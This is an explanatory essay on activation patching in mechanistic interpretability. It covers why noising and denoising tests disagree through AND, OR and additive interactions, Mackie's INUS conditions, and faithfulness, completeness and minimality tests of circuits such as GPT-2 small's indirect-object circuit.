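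*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* recommends running both tests on the same component. In 2026 a data scientist came close to doing this in a small study posted on a web forum and described as a first serious attempt at interpretability work. The study used Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. The clean prompt lists four fruits, Peach, Orange, Grape and Mango, then counts one Peach, one Orange and one Grape, so the missing fruit is Mango. The corrupted prompt counts Peach, Mango and Grape, so the missing fruit is Orange. The logit difference, "Mango" minus "Orange", was 9.35 on the clean prompt and −10.72 on the corrupted one.

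Restoring the clean output of layer 12's attention in the corrupted run recovered 79.9% of the gap. Zeroing all 16 heads of that layer in the clean run left 92.6% of the clean logit difference. So the layer looks largely sufficient but hardly necessary. In a third experiment, the author zeroed the layer in the corrupted run and got a logit difference of 0.08. The author concluded that the layer is redundant on the clean prompt but is the only path carrying the correct signal when the input is corrupted.

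In the third result, the corrupted run starts at −10.72, so a move to 0.08 means that the model lost its preference for "Orange", which is the right answer to that prompt. The experiment therefore shows that the layer is necessary for the corrupted prompt's own answer. The layer had no signal for "Mango" to carry until a patch added one. A difference between the prompts might explain why the layer matters for one and not the other. On the clean prompt, the counting follows the order of the list, so copying the list forward also gives "Mango". On the corrupted prompt, copying gives the wrong fruit, so the model has to work out which one is missing. The author did not test this explanation.

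The result on the clean prompt may also depend on the choice of zero ablation. Zeroing the layer lowered the logit difference by about 0.7 on the clean prompt and changed it by 10.8 on the corrupted prompt, which suggests that the layer pushes weakly for "Mango" on the first and strongly for "Orange" on the second. If these effects simply added up, inserting the corrupted output into the clean run would take the logit difference from 9.35 to about −2.1 and reverse the answer. This estimate is rough, since adding the effects also implies that restoring the layer would recover 57% of the gap, and the measured figure was 79.9%. Still, true noising could well have shown the layer to be necessary.

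The study covers only one pair of prompts and one model, which is too little to support a general claim. The author also misreads a 99.5% recovery from patching the first layer's MLP as a sign that the patch barely changes anything, but a patch that changes nothing scores 0. A likelier explanation is that restoring this early output gives later layers the identity of the changed word. The post carries a moderation notice citing the forum's rule against text written with language models, but this has no direct bearing on the measurements. I trust the pattern, a large restoration and a small loss from zeroing, more than the author's explanation of it.

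### When the score drops

A drop shows only that the model's answer depends on the component's clean output for these prompts, with this replacement and with the rest of the model in place. The result may not hold for other prompts. Sun ranked the connections in Gemma 2 2B by how much removing each one hurt addition, separately for each combination of digit lengths. The rankings fell into roughly five families. The connections that mattered most when the first number was longer were not the ones that mattered most when the second was longer, so calling either set "necessary for addition" would have been too broad.

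Some of the damage may come from disruption to the rest of the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) draws a parallel with zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one song region disrupts singing at once, but permanently destroying it causes only a temporary deficit. The sudden intervention disturbs the circuits downstream, so the immediate failure exaggerates the region's own contribution. Ablation in a neural network is always sudden in this sense, unless the experimenter retrains the model afterwards.

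A drop also doesn't establish what the component does. In *Ablation-Reversible Heads Don't Transfer*, Quirke (2026) examined heads that the behaviour needed, whose restored outputs brought the behaviour back, and whose activations encoded the relevant quantity linearly. Most claims about a head's role rest on less evidence. But when Quirke patched these heads' activations into a different prompt, they routinely failed to carry the computation over, in tests on three instruction-tuned models of 7–8 billion parameters and five families of computation. A head can be necessary because it supplies something general that the computation needs. *Beyond Importance* (2026) accordingly distinguishes components that transport a task's content from components whose deletion does damage.

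### When nothing happens

A null result is evidence that the model can produce this answer without this component's clean output when everything else is intact. It does not show that the component is unused.

If the component does the same thing on both prompts, patching cannot detect its contribution, although zeroing it might well make the model answer incorrectly.

The test can also miss a component because other components supply the same thing. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) traces this failure to the theory of causation behind the test, which counts something as a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. When several similar causes are present at once, none of them meets that condition, so the test systematically misses them all. Wang and colleagues found a case of this in GPT-2 small. The model could still do the indirect-object task with any single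 MLP layer after the first knocked out, but not with all of them knocked out together.

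## Why the two tests disagree: AND, OR and additive combinations

Restoring a component (denoising) and corrupting it (noising) can give opposite results even with the same prompts, metric and replacement values. This happens because a component's contribution depends on the state of the other components, which are corrupted in a denoising run and clean in a noising run. Simple arithmetic gives the size and direction of the disagreement.

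### Four runs and one subtraction

Suppose two components, A and B, are in the same layer, so neither affects the other's output. For a set S of tested components, let f(S) be the normalised score when the components in S have their clean activations, the other tested components have their corrupted ones, and everything downstream is recomputed. Two components give four scores: f(∅) with both corrupted, f(A) with only A clean, f(B) with only B clean, and f(AB) with both clean.

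A denoising experiment on A starts from f(∅) and makes A clean. A noising experiment on A starts from f(AB) and makes A corrupted, which leaves B as the only clean component:

denoising effect of A = f(A) − f(∅)

noising effect of A = f(AB) − f(B)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

noising − denoising = f(AB) − f(A) − f(B) + f(∅)

Statisticians call the right-hand side the interaction. It is zero when restoring both components gains exactly the sum of what restoring each alone gains, positive when restoring both gains more than that, and negative when it gains less. Swapping A and B doesn't change the expression, so the gap between the two tests is the same for both components.

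In the simplest case, A and B carry everything that differs between the prompts, so f(∅) = 0 and f(AB) = 1. The noising effect of A is then 1 − f(B), the amount by which B alone falls short of the clean score. This effect does not depend on f(A), the score when only A is clean. An experimenter who corrupts A, sees no damage and calls A unnecessary has shown that B alone is enough to reach the clean score.

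*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves the same identity for any single component of a transformer. Here B is the component's bypass, meaning everything else in the residual stream at the point where the component writes. For an attention head, the bypass is the stream entering the layer plus the outputs of the layer's other heads. A component and its bypass together determine everything that happens afterwards, so the end points are exactly 0 and 1. Running both tests on a component with the same pair of prompts therefore measures its interaction with the rest of the model. The formula predates interpretability research and comes from causal mediation analysis. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives it for medical studies under the name "mediated interaction".

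The bypass also avoids a problem with the two-component version. If B took A's output as input, corrupting A would also change B, but f(B) is defined for a run in which B stays clean. A component's bypass never takes the component's output as input, so corrupting the component doesn't change the bypass.

### Four combinations

The table applies the identity to four pairs of components. In every row f(∅) = 0 and f(AB) = 1.

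| Combination | f(A) | f(B) | Interaction | A: noising | A: denoising | B: noising | B: denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Additive | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Lossy backup | 1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |

In the AND row the behaviour needs both components. Corrupting either one destroys it, and restoring only one does not bring it back because the other is still corrupted. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats a medical example of this from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates certain proteins and then attacks the disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins have any effect alone, so the whole cure comes from their interaction.

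In the OR row, either component is enough, so restoring one brings back the whole behaviour and corrupting one has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda add a third component, C, which reads A and B and is the only one of the three connected to the output. C passes both tests whether it combines its inputs by AND or by OR, for the same reason as the neuron in the "Nobel Peace" circuit. An experimenter who used only the less suitable direction would therefore find C but miss A and B.

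In the additive row, each component contributes a fixed share regardless of the other, so the two tests agree. This is the only one of the four rows where a researcher can report "the importance of A" without saying which test produced the number.

The lossy backup is a weaker form of OR. A does the whole job alone, B does 70% of it alone, and the two together do no better than A. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 0.7 for the share of a lost contribution that backup heads make up. They find this somewhat reassuring, since a component whose measured effect shrinks by 70% may still show a fairly large effect. That reassurance applies to A, which scores 0.3 under noising, but not to B, which scores 0.

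So redundancy makes a component sufficient without making it necessary, and joint dependence makes a component necessary without making it sufficient.

Both patterns occur in GPT-2 small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran the two tests on all 144 heads, using 1,000 pairs of indirect-object prompts, with three unrelated names in the corrupted version. Restoring Name Mover Head 9.9 raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than any other head. Corrupting it lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, which ranked it twelfth. Its interaction is therefore about −2.28, nearly as large in magnitude as its denoising effect. Nine heads that help to detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. All nine were among the top 26 by noising, but only one, head 5.5, was among the top 26 by denoising, and restoring it raised the logit difference by just 0.02.

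### Where the gates come from

Components add their outputs to the stream, and addition alone would always produce the third row. An AND or an OR comes from the later layers that take the sum as input.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a one-layer transformer small enough to check by hand. It has two heads, each of which outputs 1, or 0 after ablation. A function m then acts on the sum x of the two outputs.

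| | x = 0 (both ablated) | x = 1 (one ablated) | x = 2 (both intact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| m(x) = max(0, x − 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| m(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The upper row is an AND gate and the lower row is an OR gate, although the heads are identical in both. In the third kind of gate, which Chen and colleagues call an ADDER, one head outputs 1.5 instead of 1 and m passes the sum through unchanged. The output is 2.5 with both heads intact, 1.5 with only the larger and 1 with only the smaller. Dividing the last two by 2.5 gives 0.6 and 0.4, the values in the additive row of the earlier table.

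The two functions differ in how they bend. The AND function is flat and then rises, so the second head to arrive gains more than the first. The OR function rises and then levels off, so the second head gains nothing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the general statement:

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in its bypass, and H̄ is the curvature of the metric as a function of the stream (its matrix of second derivatives), averaged over the values between the four runs. A non-zero interaction therefore requires both the component's output and its bypass to change between the prompts, and the later computation to curve in the directions of those changes. Softmax, normalisation layers and neuron activation functions all introduce curvature, so interactions can arise in many places in a transformer.

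A cutoff in the metric can create an OR gate on its own. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* contains a construction with n interchangeable carriers, in which the model's decision depends on whether a margin is above zero. The margin is −1 on one prompt and −1 + 1.5n on the other, so each carrier adds 1.5. With two carriers, the margins are −1 and 2. Copying one carrier into the failing run gives −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, which flips the decision. Removing one carrier's contribution from the working run gives 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which doesn't flip it. Each carrier is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the decision, even though the two combine additively in the margin and each accounts for half of the gap in both directions.

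Some of the models that researchers use to check their methods have almost no interactions. Tracr compiles a written program into the weights of a transformer, so the model's true circuit is known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 such models from a standard benchmark and found essentially no interaction in 99 of them. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so contributions seldom enter the same nonlinear function. A circuit-finding method can therefore score well on these models without having to handle redundancy.

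### What each direction recovers

Chen and colleagues apply the gates to connections instead of components. They define a gate as a receiver and the senders that feed it, and they consider the gate completely recovered if a method finds every connection from a sender to the receiver.

Their Corollary 1 is that both noising and denoising recover complete ADDER gates, but only noising recovers complete AND gates and only denoising recovers complete OR gates. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) explains this by where each experiment starts. Noising starts with every sender at 1 and moves one to 0, which changes an AND or a sum but not an OR. Denoising starts with every sender at 0 and moves one to 1, which changes an OR or a sum but not an AND.

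A greedy search, which tests connections in turn and leaves the unimportant ones corrupted, does slightly better. Suppose it applies noising to an OR gate with senders A and B. Corrupting A does nothing, so the search discards A and leaves it corrupted. Corrupting B then breaks the behaviour, because A is corrupted too, and the search keeps B. If it had started with B, it would have kept A instead. Either way, the result contains only one sender. This is a reason to distrust a circuit from a single search, since a search in a different order may return different members even if both run correctly.

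By Corollary 2, the smallest circuit that is as faithful as possible contains all the connections of every AND and ADDER gate and any one connection of every OR gate. The smallest circuit that is as complete as possible contains all the connections of every OR and ADDER gate and any one connection of every AND gate. Chen and colleagues define completeness to mean that removing the circuit from the model does as much damage as possible. This is easier to satisfy than the definition in the earlier indirect-object study, which required the circuit and the model to respond alike to the same knockouts.

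A circuit that keeps one sender of an OR gate already gets the gate's full effect, so adding a second sender makes the circuit larger but no more faithful. A circuit selected only for faithfulness and small size will therefore tend to leave out redundant parts. If the experimenter removes the one-sender circuit from the model, the other sender is still in place and the gate still works. An AND gate needs both senders, so a circuit with only one gets no effect from the gate in a circuit-only run, and removing either one from the model is enough to turn the gate off.

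Corollary 2 assumes that each receiver feeds the output directly, a condition Chen and colleagues state in a footnote. Their own illustration doesn't meet this condition. In it, A₁ AND A₂ feed B₁, A₃ OR A₄ feed B₂, and the sum of B₁ and B₂ feeds C, the only component connected to the output. The corollary's recipe for completeness gives five of the six connections among these components, but removing the two from B₁ and B₂ to C is enough to cut every route to the output. The recipe for faithfulness still works here, because a working circuit needs an unbroken route to the output, whereas a cut in one place is enough to stop it.

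Stacking AND and OR combinations also limits what we can conclude from Corollary 1. Suppose the behaviour occurs if A₁ and A₂ are both clean, or if A₃ and A₄ are both clean. Corrupting A₁ in the clean run leaves the behaviour intact, because A₃ and A₄ still produce it. Restoring A₁ in the corrupted run doesn't bring the behaviour back, because A₂ is still corrupted. Both tests give A₁ a score of 0, and the interaction between A₁ and the rest of the model is also 0. So the tests can agree even when components don't combine additively, and both can give a score of 0 to a component that plays a role in the behaviour.

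### Real components come in degrees

The gates are all-or-nothing, but a head in a language model seldom is, so the gate it seems to belong to can depend on the cutoff for counting an effect. In the lossy backup, A scores 0.3 under noising and 1 under denoising, and B scores 0 and 0.7. With a cutoff of 0.2, both tests find A and only denoising finds B, so A looks like part of an ADDER gate and B like part of an OR gate. With a cutoff of 0.5, denoising finds both and noising finds neither, so the pair looks like an ordinary OR gate. Chen and colleagues report a related problem in their discovery method, which labels additive connections as AND or OR when one of the two tests keeps many more connections than the other.

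The sign of the interaction does not settle the type of gate either. Restoring GPT-2 small's two Negative Name Mover Heads in a corrupted run makes the score worse. Their interactions with the rest of the model are positive, as in an AND gate, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues trace this to a different arrangement, in which other heads partly oppose the harm when the model is intact. To learn what a component depends on, the experimenter has to corrupt it together with particular other components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did this for the 36 pairs formed by the S-Inhibition Heads and the nine heads that detect the repeated name. In every pair, corrupting one head reduced the effect of corrupting the other, as an AND gate predicts. (For such pairs they define the interaction with the opposite sign, so their AND pairs have negative values.)

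### A gate belongs to a pair of prompts

The corrupted prompt determines both changes in the interaction formula, δ_M and δ_B. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, the first-layer head and the embedding of "Peace" form an AND gate only when the corrupted prompt changes both words. If it replaces only "Nobel", δ_B is zero for the head and they no longer form one, although the network is the same.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how closely the two tests agree by ranking the heads of GPT-2 small with each test and correlating the rankings, where 1 means the same order. On a task in which the corrupted prompt changes one word from singular to plural, the correlation was 0.996. On the indirect-object task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. With unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, it was 0.15. The heads that noising found also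 depended on the corrupted prompt. For example, noising ranked head 5.5 second with unrelated names but outside the top 26 with swapped names.

They attribute the pattern to the similarity of the prompts, which keeps both changes small. That is probably right for the single-word task, but swapping the names would make the tests agree however different the prompts were. Take one prompt in which John gives the drink and another in which Mary does, and copy a head's output from the second run into the first. This is a noising experiment for the answer "Mary" and a denoising experiment for the answer "John", and the logit difference moves by the same amount in either case. An AND gate for one answer is therefore an OR gate for the other. If the model outputs "Mary" only when two heads both push towards "Mary", then one head pushing towards "John" is enough to prevent it.

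When every prompt in a dataset serves once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one, a head's average noising effect must equal its average denoising effect, whatever the mechanism, because the interactions on individual prompts cancel, however large they are. Agreement between the two averages on such a mirrored dataset is therefore no evidence that the heads combine additively. To see redundancy, an experimenter would have to look at the prompts separately or use corrupted prompts that are not mirror images of the clean ones.

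### Causes that cover for each other

Philosophers studied the OR case long before activation patching existed. David Lewis proposed in 1973 that an event E causally depends on an event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. Noising tests the second half of this condition. Aaron Mueller's *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* uses a standard example to show the problem. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. If only one of them had thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so the breaking depends on neither throw. Yet it is hard to accept that neither throw caused it. Philosophers call such an effect overdetermined.

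In Mueller's version for a network, two neurons each raise the activation of a third almost to its maximum. When one of them is active, the other can add very little, so removing either one alone has little effect.

Mueller distinguishes this from preemption, where Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later. His example is backup heads, which the main head's activity keeps inactive. He expects ablation to find the main component and miss the backup. But ablation finds the main component only to the extent that the backup is lossy, so a perfect backup would hide it completely. Denoising also helps less here than in the OR row. The lossy-backup row applies only if B's clean activation already carries the signal. A backup that becomes active only after the main head fails is idle in the clean run, so copying its clean activation restores little or nothing,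 and it scores near zero on both tests.

Mueller responds to the objection that overdetermination matters only for yes-or-no effects, whereas effects in networks are continuous and a partly redundant component should still show a partial effect. He replies that researchers usually keep only the components above some threshold, which turns graded scores into yes-or-no decisions. Elsewhere in the paper, though, he concedes that as of 2024 he knew of no demonstrated case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that he thought similar components would more often add to one another than replace one another. The scores for head 9.9 show that large negative interactions occur, but they don't establish simultaneous overdetermination. The head's small noising effect could mean that other heads were already supplying the same signal, or that later heads changed their behaviour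 once head 9.9's signal was gone.

Researchers can use Mackie's account of causation instead of Lewis's. In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) considers what investigators mean when they say that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit was not necessary, since an overturned stove could also have started a fire, and it was not sufficient, since nothing would have burned without flammable material nearby. But it was sufficient together with the flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler, and those other conditions would not have been sufficient without it. Mackie calls the short circuit an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. In symbols, A is an INUS condition of a result if "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for that result, and neither A nor X is sufficient alone.

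In the stacked example, A₁ is an INUS condition that both single tests miss. It is insufficient without A₂, though the two are sufficient together, and the pair is unnecessary because A₃ and A₄ can replace it.

A component in a plain OR gate fits the strict definition of an INUS condition less neatly, because that definition excludes factors that are sufficient alone. Mackie's wider term, "at least an INUS condition", includes them. Which term applies depends on what counts as background. No head can produce "Mary" without the later layers that read its output and the parts of the prompt that the corruption left alone. If the experimenter treats these as fixed background, which Mackie calls the causal field, a redundant head is sufficient. If they count as further conditions, they are the X in the formula, and the head is an INUS condition in the strict sense. Mackie regards the choice as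 "in general an arbitrary matter", provided that nobody treats the same feature both ways at once. In a patching experiment, the pair of prompts largely determines the background, because anything that stays the same in both runs belongs to it.

Mackie's account does not count two redundant heads as two causes of the result on a particular prompt, because it says A caused a result only if the other sufficient conditions were absent on that occasion. If two bullets from a firing squad pass through a man's heart at the same time, neither counts as the cause, and Mackie thinks people would ordinarily hesitate to call either one the cause too. The term therefore suits a claim about the part a head can play across prompts better than a claim that the head produced one particular answer.

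Applying the idea to a circuit would mean listing its minimal sufficient sets, the sets of components that produce the behaviour alone and stop producing it if any member is removed. Mechanistic Validity's *A10 — Regularity / INUS Conditions*, part of an online catalogue of tests for circuit claims, proposes this and describes a circuit as an OR of ANDs, with one AND for each set. A component in every set is necessary, and one in only some sets is replaceable. The catalogue also calls a component in just one set a critical point of failure, which is true only if there are no other sets. In the stacked example, A₁ belongs to one of two sets, and the model can still produce the behaviour through the other set when A₁ is removed.

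The catalogue has no working program for finding the sets, and the obvious obstacle is the amount of computation. A circuit of 26 heads, the size of the indirect-object circuit, has 2²⁶ subsets, or about 67 million, and each would need its own patched run on every pair of prompts.

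## Testing a whole circuit: run it alone, then remove it

A 26-head circuit has about 67 million subsets, too many to patch one by one, so most researchers who propose a circuit start with two runs that treat it as a single object. In the circuit-only run, the model runs on the clean prompt while the experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit. If the behaviour survives, the circuit is sufficient for it. In the whole-circuit knockout, the experimenter ablates the circuit and leaves the rest of the model intact. If the behaviour disappears, the circuit is necessary.

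### Why ablating the rest tests the circuit

The circuit-only run is easy to misread because it uses noising, which tests necessity, to test whether a circuit is sufficient. The model processes the clean prompt while corrupted or averaged activations replace those of every component outside the circuit, so the run tests whether the model needs those components. If it can do the task without them, the circuit is sufficient. Any ablation run therefore tests both whether the model needs the ablated part and whether the remaining part can do the task alone. Knocking out a circuit is the same run as isolating its complement, the set of all components outside it.

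Restoring the circuit's clean activations in a corrupted run also tests sufficiency, but it can give a different answer from running the circuit alone. For example, suppose a model is a chain of two components, where A copies the input, B copies A's output, and the model's final output copies B. The clean input is 1 and the corrupted input is 0, so a final output of 1 means the behaviour is present.

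| Proposed circuit | Restored in the corrupted run | Circuit-only run | Knockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Restoring A alone succeeds because B recomputes from A's clean output and passes the result on. The circuit-only run of A alone fails because B is outside the circuit and frozen at 0, so A's correct output goes no further. Restoring B alone also succeeds, because the final output depends only on B. The circuit-only run of B alone fails because B recomputes from A's ablated output. Only the full chain passes both tests, because restoration works for any cross-section of a mechanism, while the circuit-only run requires an unbroken path from the input to the output.

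Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion I2 — Sufficiency*, another entry in the catalogue of tests, lists the two procedures as alternative ways to show sufficiency and suggests a pass mark of 70% recovery for both. It also requires researchers to report which one they used, which matters a good deal because a circuit consisting of A alone would score 100% on restoration and 0% on the other. Restoring A works perfectly even though A is upstream of B, which contradicts the entry's argument that a successful restoration rules out a component that is merely upstream of the real mechanism.

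For a circuit made of connections, the tester must also decide which connections count as outside it. Suppose A also sends its output directly to the final output, and the proposed circuit contains only the connections from A to B and from B to the output. In what Bayat Makou and colleagues call edge-level evaluation, the direct connection carries A's corrupted value because it isn't in the circuit. In source-level evaluation, a component with at least one connection in the circuit sends its clean value along all its connections, including the direct one. Source-level evaluation is more permissive, and can credit a circuit with effects that come through a connection the circuit doesn't include.

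### The indirect-object circuit on its own

Wang and colleagues evaluated their 26 heads in GPT-2 small with a circuit-only run. Each unit of the circuit was one head at one token position, and the circuit contains 1.1% of all such pairs. They ran the model on ordinary indirect-object sentences and replaced every head output outside the circuit with its average over sentences with three unrelated names.

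Let f(C(X); X) be the logit difference on sentence X when only circuit C is running, and let F(C) be its average over sentences:

F(C) = E[f(C(X); X)]

Writing M for the whole model, they define faithfulness as the gap

|F(M) − F(C)|

A smaller gap means a more faithful circuit. With F(M) = 3.56, the gap was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's score. (The paper's numbers don't quite agree here either. An appendix table gives the intact circuit a score of 2.62, which would be 74%.)

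In the "circuit alone" run, they switched off only the attention heads outside the circuit, so the MLP layers, normalisation layers and embeddings all kept working. The MLP layers matter a good deal, since the full model's logit difference was −1.1 without those after the first. The 87% therefore shows that these 26 heads are enough without the other attention heads, as long as the rest of the model is intact.

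The formula also compares two averages, so a circuit that scores too high on some sentences and too low on others can still look faithful. The same cancellation can happen between components. For comparison, Wang and colleagues built a "naïve" circuit of 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit. It contains the Name Mover Heads, the S-Inhibition Heads, two Duplicate Token Heads, two Induction Heads and the Previous Token Heads, which pass information about each token to the one after it. It omits the Negative Name Mover Heads and the backup heads. Its gap was 0.1, which is smaller than the full circuit's 0.46, though they call the two comparable. The omissions probably offset one another. Removing the two negative heads from the full circuit raises its score to 4.07, well above the model's, while leaving out heads that help lowers it again.

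### Completeness and minimality

A faithful circuit can thus omit half of the relevant heads. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an invented model that contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, which share no components. Each is a chain that does the whole task, and the model succeeds if either one does. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores 0, and a researcher has found only C₁.

- F(C₁) = 1 and F(M) = 1, so C₁ is perfectly faithful. It is sufficient.
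- F(M \ C₁) = 1, where M \ C₁ is the model with C₁ knocked out, because C₂ still works. So C₁ is not necessary.

This is the same problem as the OR gate, but with whole circuits instead of components. Wang and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce exact duplicates, but they think redundancy is more likely when a study covers only one of the many tasks a model was trained on.

Their completeness criterion detects the missing circuit. For every subset K of the circuit, the incompleteness score

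|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

should be small, which means the circuit and the model respond alike when the experimenter knocks out the same components in both. For the invented model, take C = C₁ and K = C₁. The circuit has nothing left and scores 0, while the model still has C₂ and scores 1. The incompleteness score is 1, the largest possible value here.

The two whole-circuit tests are the extreme cases of this criterion. If K is empty, the formula reduces to the faithfulness gap. If K is the whole circuit, the formula compares the knocked-out model with the circuit after all its components have been removed, so a small score means the two perform about equally. The other subsets test whether the circuit and the model also perform similarly when only part of the circuit is missing.

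Completeness alone would allow a circuit to include the entire model. Minimality excludes superfluous parts. For every component v in the circuit there should be a set K of other circuit components for which

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

is large. In words, v must make a difference in some setting, though perhaps not in the intact circuit. In the invented model, removing one component of C₁ from the combined circuit C₁ ∪ C₂ changes nothing, because C₂ covers for it. Once K = C₂ is out of the way, removing the same component destroys the behaviour. So the combined circuit is minimal even though no single component in it is necessary.

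Later researchers use the same words for other quantities. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* credits its metrics to Wang and colleagues, but its necessity score is the model's accuracy without the circuit, so a low score means the circuit is necessary. Its minimality score is the fraction of the model's connections that the circuit includes. According to *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a study of subject–verb agreement, existing work calls a circuit complete if ablating it hurts performance as much as ablating every component under consideration. This covers only the case where K is the whole circuit. The researchers avoid faithfulness in their own experiments because they often test single components and find their complement hard to define.

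### How the indirect-object circuit did

A full check of completeness would test every subset of the circuit, so Wang and colleagues sampled subsets in three ways. They drew ten sets at random, removed whole classes of heads, such as all the Name Movers, and ran a greedy search that built up K one head at a time to make the score as bad as possible.

The first two methods gave small incompleteness scores for the full circuit but showed that the naïve circuit was incomplete. When the experimenters removed the same heads from the model and the naïve circuit, the model kept a much higher score because it still had heads that the naïve circuit lacked. The clearest case is removing the Name Movers, because backup heads in the model take over. The full circuit's 13 extra heads therefore didn't improve faithfulness, but they made the circuit considerably more complete under ordinary knockouts.

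The greedy search found sets with incompleteness scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference of 3.56. The 87% for faithfulness is a separate measurement. The sets mix heads with different functions. One consists of two Name Movers, two Induction Heads and a Previous Token Head, and Wang and colleagues couldn't tell what these heads had in common. The naïve circuit did about as badly as the full one under this search.

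The full circuit fails the criterion. The criterion covers every subset, so one bad set is enough, even if it came from a search for the worst case. At least one thing that GPT-2 small does to complete these sentences is missing from the 26 heads, or works differently when the other heads are running. The sets that Wang and colleagues list also don't include the whole circuit, which would be the simplest removal test, so they report how well the circuit works alone but not how badly the model does without it.

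Every head passed the minimality test, though some barely did. Removing head 8.10 after the other three S-Inhibition Heads cuts the circuit's score from 1.01 to 0.24. Removing head 9.0 after the Name Movers and the negative heads cuts it from 0.45 to 0.41, a change of about 1% of the full model's score. The test measures the absolute change in score, so a head can also pass if removing it raises the score. For example, removing the third Name Mover, 9.6, once heads 9.9 and 10.0 are gone raises the score from 1.91 to 2.11.

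### Better than a random circuit?

An 87% recovery is hard to judge on its own. A random collection of heads might do nearly as well, or removing any 26 heads might hurt performance as much as removing the circuit. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests for such possibilities and applied them to six published circuits. Two came from models compiled by Tracr. Two came from GPT-2 small: the indirect-object circuit and a "greater-than" circuit, which completes phrases like "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The last two came from very small transformers. One continues repeated patterns, and the other predicts the next variable name in a Python docstring (a comment that describes a function).

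They represent a circuit as a set of connections and, in most experiments, replace the activations on the other connections with values from a matched prompt. Their measure of faithfulness compares circuit and model sentence by sentence before averaging, so opposite errors don't cancel. Three tests are strict:

- Equivalence: the circuit should outscore the model on about half of the examples, within a tolerance of 0.1.
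- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the damaged model's score on an example should carry no information about the intact model's score on it.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing a connection from a random path that the experimenter has added to the circuit.

Two further tests compare knocking out the circuit with knocking out random circuits of the same size, drawn either from outside the circuit or from the whole model. Shi and colleagues ran these tests only on the four discovered circuits.

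| Test | Compiled circuits | Repeated patterns | Indirect object | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Independence | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Minimality | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Knockout worse than a random circuit from outside | – | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Knockout worse than a random circuit from the whole model | – | pass | pass | pass | fail |

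None of the four discovered circuits performs just like the model it came from. Three also fail the independence test, because the model's performance with the circuit removed still depends on the intact model's performance. This suggests that removing the circuit doesn't remove everything the model uses for the task. Passing the test is weaker evidence than it looks, because Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often it misses a real dependence.

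Comparisons with random circuits give more favorable results. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. This is a fairly low bar, because a random circuit fails as soon as it misses one connection that matters. The result shows that the published circuits contain most of the important connections, but it reveals little about how many unimportant ones they contain. Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit and about 50% in the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness. That agrees poorly with the minimality result of 2022, but the two tests differ. Wang and colleagues tested each head after removing its substitutes, whereas Shi and colleagues removed connections from the otherwise intact circuit, where losing a redundant connection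 has little effect.

Shi and colleagues found that, for the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone. This did not happen when they replaced activations with zeros. A likely explanation is that replacing every activation with its value from the matched prompt reproduces the model's behaviour on that prompt, whereas replacing only the circuit's activations mixes the two prompts, which can move the score further from the original than the matched prompt does. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from a knockout is not enough to judge a circuit, particularly when the replacement values come from another prompt.

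### Models built to have small circuits

A circuit might do better on both tests in a model whose training kept its mechanisms separate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, so each neuron connects to few others.

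They wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two continuations. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss (a measure of prediction error) at 0.15, with every other node frozen at its average over the training data. The nodes are much smaller than attention heads, down to single neurons and single channels of the residual stream. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

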